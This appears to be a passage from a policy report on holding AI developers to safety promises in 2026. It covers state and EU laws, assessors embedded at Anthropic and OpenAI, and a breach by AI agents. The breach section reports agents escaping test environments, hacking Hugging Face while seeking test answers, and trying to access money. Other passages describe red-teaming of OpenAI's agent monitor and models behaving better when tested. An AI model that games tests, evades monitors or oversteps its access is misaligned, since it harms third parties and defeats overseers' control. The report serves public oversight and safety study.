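The state's attorney general can sue over a breach of any of these duties. The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

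The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to show that they comply. They can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act regardless. The Act applies to both Meta, which refused to sign, and xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

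| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the company publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework | Summaries of its framework and model reports where necessary. The full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
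| What counts as a breach | Failing to publish or report, misleading statements, or not following its own framework | Similar | Failing the Act's duties. Breaking the Code is evidence of this, not an offence in itself |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

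No company appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws so far.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. The smallest developer that the main rules cover has $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that. If holding back a finished model would cost a company $100 million, even the full penalty for ten violations would not change its decision. By contrast, a company with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion under the European maximum.

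California's law probably does more by helping to detect violations than by fining companies for them. An attorney general who sues can demand internal documents, which no reporter or rival can do. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules would also be useful to insurers, customers and anyone suing over an injury. So the law could increase the penalties these groups impose, even though its own are small.

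SB 53 still lets each company write its own standard, so a developer that promises little can comply with little effort, much as a chemical company could satisfy Responsible Care by choosing an easy target. The state laws also may not last. Congress has already tried to override state AI rules, and Duball noted a renewed push to do so.

### The complaint against OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

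This model was the first that OpenAI had treated as reaching its High threshold for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that the *Preparedness Framework* therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had High cyber ability and could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI didn't think this model had shown that it could work that way.

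The Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because a sentence in the framework linked a particular safeguard to a particular threshold. OpenAI's defence rested on the least clear part of that sentence. Without a law, the argument would have ended with each side preferring its own reading. Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask a court which reading is right. The Midas Project can't sue under the Act because only the attorney general can, and he does not appear to have announced any action.

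An outside group could therefore find and publicise the alleged breach, but had to rely on one elected official, the attorney general, to pursue it. The attorney general has limited staff and many other laws to enforce. Bovens's ombudsman is in a similar position to the outside group, but a parliament can at least debate the ombudsman's report in public, while an attorney general who declines to sue need not say why.

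### Promises to customers and investors

Laws much older than SB 53 can also penalize companies for breaking voluntary promises. American consumer law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, even about things they had no duty to promise.

Privacy policies are the best precedent. Few American websites had to have one in the 1990s, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered it deceptive for a company to publish a policy and then break it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement with the FTC over its privacy promises. By the same reasoning, a developer could face a deception claim if it says it tests every model before release but doesn't.

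This is hard to apply to AI safety for two reasons. The statement has to be definite enough to be false, and a promise to make risks "sufficiently minimized" may not be. It also has to matter to the customer, and someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets might struggle to show that they chose it because of its maker's policy on biological weapons. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. After the White House meeting in September, Trump listed the bodies that would deal with people who misuse AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

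#### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business and its risks in a prospectus. Under American securities law, people who buy the shares can sue over a materially false statement in the filing, usually without proving that the company intended to mislead them. A false statement about safety testing that has no legal consequences in a blog post can therefore make the company liable to investors if it appears in a prospectus.

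Anthropic's prospectus was leaked in September 2026. In it, the company set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion but warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. It also warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that autonomous abilities could increase the harm done by errors or misaligned models.

These warnings are candid, but they mainly protect Anthropic. An investor who has read that the product might cause a catastrophe would struggle to claim later that the company hid the risk. Securities law also protects shareholders, whose interests differ from the public's. They lose money if a company hides a safety failure and the share price falls when the truth comes out, but also if the company holds back a profitable model to keep a promise.

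#### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. The groups want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

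The groups claim that developing these models is unfair to the public, whatever the companies have said about safety. They are not trying to enforce a promise, as they would be if they accused a company of deception for failing to do what it said. If they won, the result would go far beyond anything in a safety framework.

Private plaintiffs face serious obstacles under this law. They must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice, which helps groups like Public Citizen. But a judge may well think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry. The law does at least suit the request, because it lets courts order a business to stop, though it doesn't let private plaintiffs collect damages.

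The suit could also discourage the openness that public accountability depends on. In the antitrust case filed in September, the plaintiffs used Amodei's remark about a waiver against his company. Now other plaintiffs are using executives' warnings about extinction. A lawyer advising an AI company would probably tell its leaders to talk less about danger, and the public would then know less about what they expect.

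### Separate documents for the law

Once a company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise less in it. The leading companies have responded by writing two documents instead.

| | Voluntary policy | Document written for the law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research; a promise to stop development at the Critical level | *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026): cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
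| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*: regular Risk Reports, public goals, conditional promises to delay | *Frontier Compliance Framework* (December 2025): cyberattacks; the same kinds of weapon; sabotage and loss of control |

OpenAI says its new document applies relevant parts of its approach to specific legal obligations. Practices that go beyond what the law requires stay in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it may go further than the rules or differ from them.

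The separation matters because SB 53 enforces the framework that a company publishes to comply with it. The Midas Project based its complaint on the *Preparedness Framework*, but after May 2026 OpenAI could answer a similar complaint by saying that its compliance framework is the legally relevant document. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors and its deadline for Risk Reports would be enforceable only if its compliance framework also included them. The rule about explaining changes within 30 days would presumably also apply only to the compliance framework, so a company could weaken its voluntary policy without having to give the state a reason. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader and covers what a company says elsewhere.

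There is a reasonable case for two documents. If every sentence in the voluntary policy could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. A company can also experiment more freely with a new kind of report if publishing it late doesn't break the law. Readers still need to know which promises the state will enforce, and companies could mark them.

#### What the laws have added

In some respects the law goes beyond what the companies had offered. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its *Preparedness Framework*. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always assess, and it is back in OpenAI's governance framework, which lists the same four risks as the Code.

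California's SB 53 also covers smaller disasters. It applies to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The EU Code contains a version of the promise that companies have been abandoning. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, so the limit is not fixed, but the AI Office can question the criteria and ask for the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. On this point, the code may now bind them more than their own voluntary policies do, though it receives much less attention.

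The laws have probably had their largest effect on the companies that had promised the least. xAI ignored months of criticism, then published a revised framework that cites California's Act. Employees have some legal protection even at companies without a published whistleblowing policy.

It is harder to show that the laws caused the leading companies to weaken their promises. By April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all added exceptions to their own promises in case rivals were careless. Anthropic replaced its central rule two months after the Act took effect, but none of the reasons it gave concerned the law.

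The next laws could repeat SB 53's main weakness. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Google's plan for a new federal body includes annual audits by established firms, which would at first check whether a company had followed its own stated process. A company could therefore pass by following an undemanding process. Anthropic's plan would let an agency judge the model itself and stop its release, and would assign assessors at random so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

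## Outside assessors with access inside the companies

An outside assessor is an independent organisation that a company lets in to check its models or practices. Rivals and campaign groups, by contrast, mostly see what the company chooses to show them. Anthropic proposes assigning assessors at random, but this would need a supply of people who can tell a careful AI company from a careless one, and until 2026 hardly anyone had been in a position to try.

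Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish all the evidence. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The Seoul commitments allow companies to share such details with "trusted actors", and Anthropic has given that role to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

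### From testing a model to working in the building

For several years, companies have let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how this worked for GPT-5. Outside groups tested early versions of the model for abilities such as hacking and deceiving overseers. Some received versions without the usual safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI offered to pay every tester and never tied payment to the result. But its sample contract required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and made its own terms confidential.

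Apollo Research studies "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo wants to do the deeper work itself, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its point about procedures is hard to dispute because questioning a model can't show whether its developer was monitoring it.

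A reviewer can instead check the company's written case that its model is safe. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the full text of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and judged whether Anthropic had been right to remove passages from the public version. For a review of another report, on automated AI research, METR saw five passages that the public couldn't, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This kind of access is good for catching weak arguments, but a reviewer is much less likely to catch a fault that the company's own staff have missed, because it won't be in the report and the reviewer won't know to ask about it.

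METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined the two methods. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. The companies also approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and a company that disliked its result could withdraw.

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months and can follow up on what it finds. In September 2026, Amodei described an ambitious version of this role, in which embedded teams would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage.

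### The arrangements of 2026

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separately provides for outside review of the company's Risk Reports.

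| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Review of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individuals Transluce sends | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Scope | Broad: risks, incidents and practices | A narrower topic agreed with each assessor | The report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, as the policy lays down |
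| What it may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Selected models, records, documents and staff | The report, with redactions only for legal reasons |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions and for time to fix problems first | The reviewer must protect confidential information and should comment within 30 days |
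| Conflicts of interest | No shares in Anthropic and no financial dependence on it | Disclosure of conflicts, and cool-off periods | No financial interest, and no relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic |
| Can the company end it? | Yes, since no law requires it | The pilots are temporary, and OpenAI decides on any further access | Yes, by changing the policy with its board's approval |

The four organisations at OpenAI have different jobs:

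- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. They are checking whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
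- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks closer to contract work than to assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

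In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

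OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Even if all of that is true, the pilots are not what Altman promised. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but he still thought the company was retreating from the pledge.

If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps gossip from being published as a finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its employees' evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may still report the refusal.

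The other restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one but can't publish results about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers are accountable to that committee for these models but not to the public. Yet the potential for harm from internally used models is one of the main reasons for giving assessors access.

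The terms are still a clear improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contract. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the conditions of its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish a record of what it asked to see and what OpenAI declined to show it.

#### When Anthropic must ask for a review

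Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review only if the report covers a model that is "highly capable", in the narrow sense used in Anthropic's promises to delay, and the redactions are so heavy that readers of the public version couldn't judge the conclusion for themselves. Anthropic can therefore avoid a compulsory review by publishing more, which is a sensible incentive. For less capable models, it can redact as much as it likes without a review unless the Trust asks for one, and the Trust may ask for one that stays private.

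The timing further weakens the review, because Anthropic's managers normally approve the report and any plans that depend on it before the company has to send it to outside reviewers. The reviewers can embarrass Anthropic over a decision, but probably too late to change it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before its board considers a report.

About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This check might have found the late and incomplete tests that Anthropic itself reported in 2024. It wouldn't have covered whether Anthropic was right to call the resulting risk minimal, because the policy limits the check to procedure.

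### What METR found at OpenAI

The best evidence of what inside access adds comes from an exercise that OpenAI allowed before any of these agreements. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two testers could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's instructions and company documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several previously unknown gaps.

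Outsiders knew from OpenAI's August disclosure that the monitoring didn't cover every training run, but they couldn't tell how well it would work against an agent trying to evade it. Testing ChatGPT wouldn't have shown them, because the monitor isn't part of any product. A reviewer with only a written report would have seen OpenAI's own opinion of the system, and OpenAI's staff hadn't found these gaps.

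OpenAI says it has fixed all the problems that affect its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this, as Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) noted. In October OpenAI also announced, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. That expansion is not entirely due to METR, since it was already under way during the exercise, but the repairs are a more direct result of the visit. METR and OpenAI have reached a preliminary agreement on a second test of the monitoring, which could show whether the repairs worked.

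The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The two researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff, and METR published a shorter account on 22 October, about ten weeks after they had finished. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR described the exercise as a trial of deep access, not an attempt at full transparency. There was a good reason to wait, because publishing weaknesses before they are fixed can help people exploit them. But OpenAI published its plan for releasing Astra on 1 September, and anyone who judged the company's safety work that month did so without knowing METR's findings.

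OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors now include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short wait makes sense for a security flaw, but much less for a finding that the company ignored its own policy, which an attacker couldn't exploit.

### How independent can an invited guest be?

A few days after Amodei made his pledge, Gyges answered the question in his title with a flat no. He argued that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

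The charge of closeness rests partly on METR's own acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the standards for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have dated or lived with. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports cover much the same relationships, but they don't exclude friends. Excluding friends might leave very few candidates, because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for AI companies, used to, or know people who do.

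Money is less of a problem for METR than for most auditors. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it should be able to survive without any one company's goodwill. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from Anthropic employees. The larger share from Anthropic employees might raise more concern about bias against OpenAI than about bias in its favour.

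Assessors depend on companies more for access than for money. An assessor that loses access can no longer do the work that makes it useful, so it has a reason to phrase a harsh finding gently. Ending access would also hurt the company. If Anthropic ended METR's access, the news would be public within a day, and most people would assume the worst. A company that wanted less scrutiny would do better to answer questions slowly and approve fewer requests. Transluce's public record of refused requests should make this harder at OpenAI.

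Another problem is that the same few organisations do nearly all the assessing. METR appears in all three columns of the table, so it may miss the same problems at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It does have some bargaining power, since neither company could easily find a more lenient assessor that was also credible. Anthropic is trying to bring in more assessors. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, though on more restrictive terms than METR's, and is talking to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

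An assessor that holds several companies' secrets is also a target for attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, thieves stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its network that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. A company that cites such risks when it limits access may have a legitimate concern.

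#### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The two do similar daily work, but American bank examiners have legal authority. A bank can't choose its examiners, refuse them records or ask them to leave, and the agencies that send them can order it to change how it operates. METR has no such authority over Anthropic. Gyges thought the comparison was so misleading that it looked like an attempt to evade real oversight.

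METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its conclusions. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors may not hear of a problem until the bank is in trouble. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors that the public hadn't seen. Anthropic can remove material from what METR publishes only if it falls into categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may then say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

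### Evidence for other people to use

In the earlier formula for credible promises, an assessor that can publish but can't punish raises the chance that somebody sees a breach, but leaves the penalty to others. Transluce accepts this and says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public accountability and oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

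Others do sometimes act on what assessors publish. In November METR reported on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR found that the report had raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its successors unaided, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. Competitors could have guessed at this use of AI from the speed of Anthropic's releases, but their guess would have been much easier to dismiss.

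Assessors could also weaken public pressure. A company with METR in its offices can tell reporters and legislators that independent experts are checking its work, and most reporters and legislators won't read far enough to learn what the experts were allowed to examine. The four topics agreed at OpenAI, for example, don't include whether the company has kept the promises in its *Preparedness Framework*. Assessors could find no sign of scheming in the models they covered while OpenAI was breaking a promise about biological weapons.

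Apollo proposes that companies make specific safety claims, which assessors would then try to verify or disprove. Assessors could not test a phrase as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized".

A published assessment can be useful even with passages removed. If METR reported that Anthropic had removed a passage without good reason, readers still wouldn't know what the passage said, but California's attorney general would know which document to demand.

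## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the pressures that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Nobody had told them to do this; they were looking for the answers to the test. Over the next eleven weeks, OpenAI came under pressure from Hugging Face, reporters, AI researchers, legislators and the courts, while one of its upcoming models triggered the strictest rule in its safety framework. Most of these pressures have known dates, so it is possible to rule some out as causes of what OpenAI did.

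### The sequence of events

- 16 July: Hugging Face, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached some of its internal data and credentials. It had informed law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and on a more capable research prototype.
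- By 10 August: Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar cases.
- 7 August: in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some work on the model.
- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*.
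- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report on the breach.
- 1 September: OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.
- 29 September: a non-profit law group sued OpenAI over the breach, and the New York Times reported that executives had ignored staff warnings. OpenAI joined the White House accord the same day.

### Why OpenAI owned up

The intrusion ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert in OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, which led to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI went public the next day.

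By then OpenAI had little chance of keeping the secret. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have worked out the rest, so the chance of detection in the earlier formula for credible promises was close to 1. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, thought OpenAI had likely felt forced to disclose, partly because Hugging Face had already gone public.

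OpenAI's handling of an earlier incident supports Linch's view. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity by agents in the research systems, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, reported a flaw to the software's maker and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. In late August, OpenAI's technical report described these missed signals, and Axios covered them in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

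The later incident was more serious because it harmed another company, but the difference in response is still striking. The internal incident led to an interruption of about two days and a private report to a supplier. The later one, whose victim had already gone public, led to a public admission within a day of OpenAI making the connection.

Reporters probably influenced how much OpenAI explained more than whether it confessed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with the short update OpenAI had posted on 28 July. On the day the article appeared, OpenAI added that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour and would publish their findings. But that work was already under way, and OpenAI had promised on 21 July to provide further details, so the article can at most have hurried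 the announcement.

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million and for the full traces of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study them. OpenAI's technical report contains a dated list of key events, which is useful but much less than a full trace.

### Which pressures came before which changes

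The table shows the pressures OpenAI faced before each change. "Possible" means that no lawsuit over the breach is known yet, but someone could still sue.

| Change at OpenAI | Victim | Rivals | Press | Staff | Government | Litigation | Own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, 21 July | Yes | No | Little | Private warnings | Existing laws | Possible | No |
| Training pause, begun by about 4 August | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Open letter | Existing laws, perhaps bills | Possible | Probably not |
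| Controls on Astra, 7 August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open letter | Laws and bills | Possible | Yes |
| Framework revision, 18 August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open letter | Laws and bills | Possible | Yes |
| Technical report, 26 August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open letter | Laws and bills | Possible | No |
| Limits on Astra's release, 1 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open letter | Laws and bills | Possible | Yes |

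The training pause can be inferred to have begun by about 4 August, because on 18 August OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause as already over. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, so the Critical threshold can't easily explain the pause. In September, OpenAI linked the pause to the breach.

The table leaves out self-protection. The agents had also taken control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and any company would want to stop that whatever outsiders thought. This could explain most of the emergency shutdowns in July. It explains less well why OpenAI kept the largest training run on hold until 28 August, because OpenAI wanted the results and was losing time to competitors. Outside pressure may have made the longer delay easier to accept, but OpenAI has published nothing that distinguishes the effect of that pressure from the effect of ordinary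 caution.

The most lasting change is probably the wider monitoring of agents. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The model that escaped had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Before July, no rival, reporter or customer could have seen that the monitoring was missing. After the breach exposed the gap, OpenAI accepted a considerable computing bill to close it.

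More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies also called for restraint in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research, because they thought no company could easily slow down alone. Three weeks later, OpenAI released a statement on "pacing" its own development. The shared word might be a sign of the letter's influence, but OpenAI's pause went further than anything the employees had asked of a single company.

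The government had not ordered OpenAI to do anything about the breach, as far as is known. Members of Congress were proposing new powers, though. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes two bills:

- The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems.

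A company facing bills like these has a reason to show that it can stop on its own. Laws already in force in California and the European Union may also have mattered, since OpenAI had published its governance framework for them in May. But the breach also gave legislators a reason to act, so their pressure came at the same time as everyone else's.

OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra as reasons for revising the *Preparedness Framework*. It seems to have left the Critical threshold unchanged, since it used the same definition on 1 September as on 7 August. The obvious fear was that OpenAI would move the threshold before Astra reached it.

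### What the Critical threshold did

The framework did not prevent the breach. Its main rule requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage.

A model meets one of the two definitions of Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's technical report describes agents attacking "hardened production environments" without a person directing them, which sounds close to this definition. But OpenAI locked the prototype away without rating it Critical, and calls Astra the first model it has designated at that level. It was therefore much easier for critics to show that OpenAI had done harm than that it had broken a promise.

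The threshold changed how OpenAI handled Astra. On 7 August, the day it announced its preliminary finding, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk.

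The threshold also restricted who could use the model. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and later to more people working on defence. It expected its checks to interrupt some legitimate security work. Hugging Face had just had the same problem when commercial models' safeguards blocked its attempt to analyse the attack, and it had to use an open model.

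But the delay was short, and OpenAI decided when to end it. The announcement that Astra might be Critical came 25 days before the judgment that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI never stopped all work on the model, since it let tasks that met the new security standards continue. It restarted the large training run for future versions four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

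OpenAI did publish some evidence for its judgment. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations modelled on the breach, with the usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI was relying on other safeguards to catch those. An outsider could not tell from the words "sufficiently minimize" whether these figures were good enough.

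#### Would OpenAI have acted without it?

OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra in some way. Its models had just broken into another company, and Astra was better at hacking than the model it had already released. A careless launch could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or government intervention. Officials had already limited early access to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated only High.

There is some evidence that the framework can prompt action without a scandal. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. But the record is mixed, given the Midas Project's complaint about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

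The threshold most likely affected timing and publicity. It gave OpenAI's staff an agreed point at which to stop and ask for more protection, and OpenAI told the public within a day that Astra might have reached it. Such an announcement also advertises a model's capabilities, so it was not purely a sacrifice. The breach probably had more influence than the threshold on how strict the new controls were.

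OpenAI may also have held back a later version. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, says OpenAI had announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, while *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) describes the release as paused. Abandoning a nearly finished model would be a much bigger concession than delaying one for a few weeks. But by late September OpenAI was under every kind of pressure in the table, so the date alone can't show which one was responsible.

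### Rivals with the same problem

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic found that several Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had hacked into three organisations, at least one of them as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and had uploaded malicious code to a software repository, according to the Center for AI Safety.

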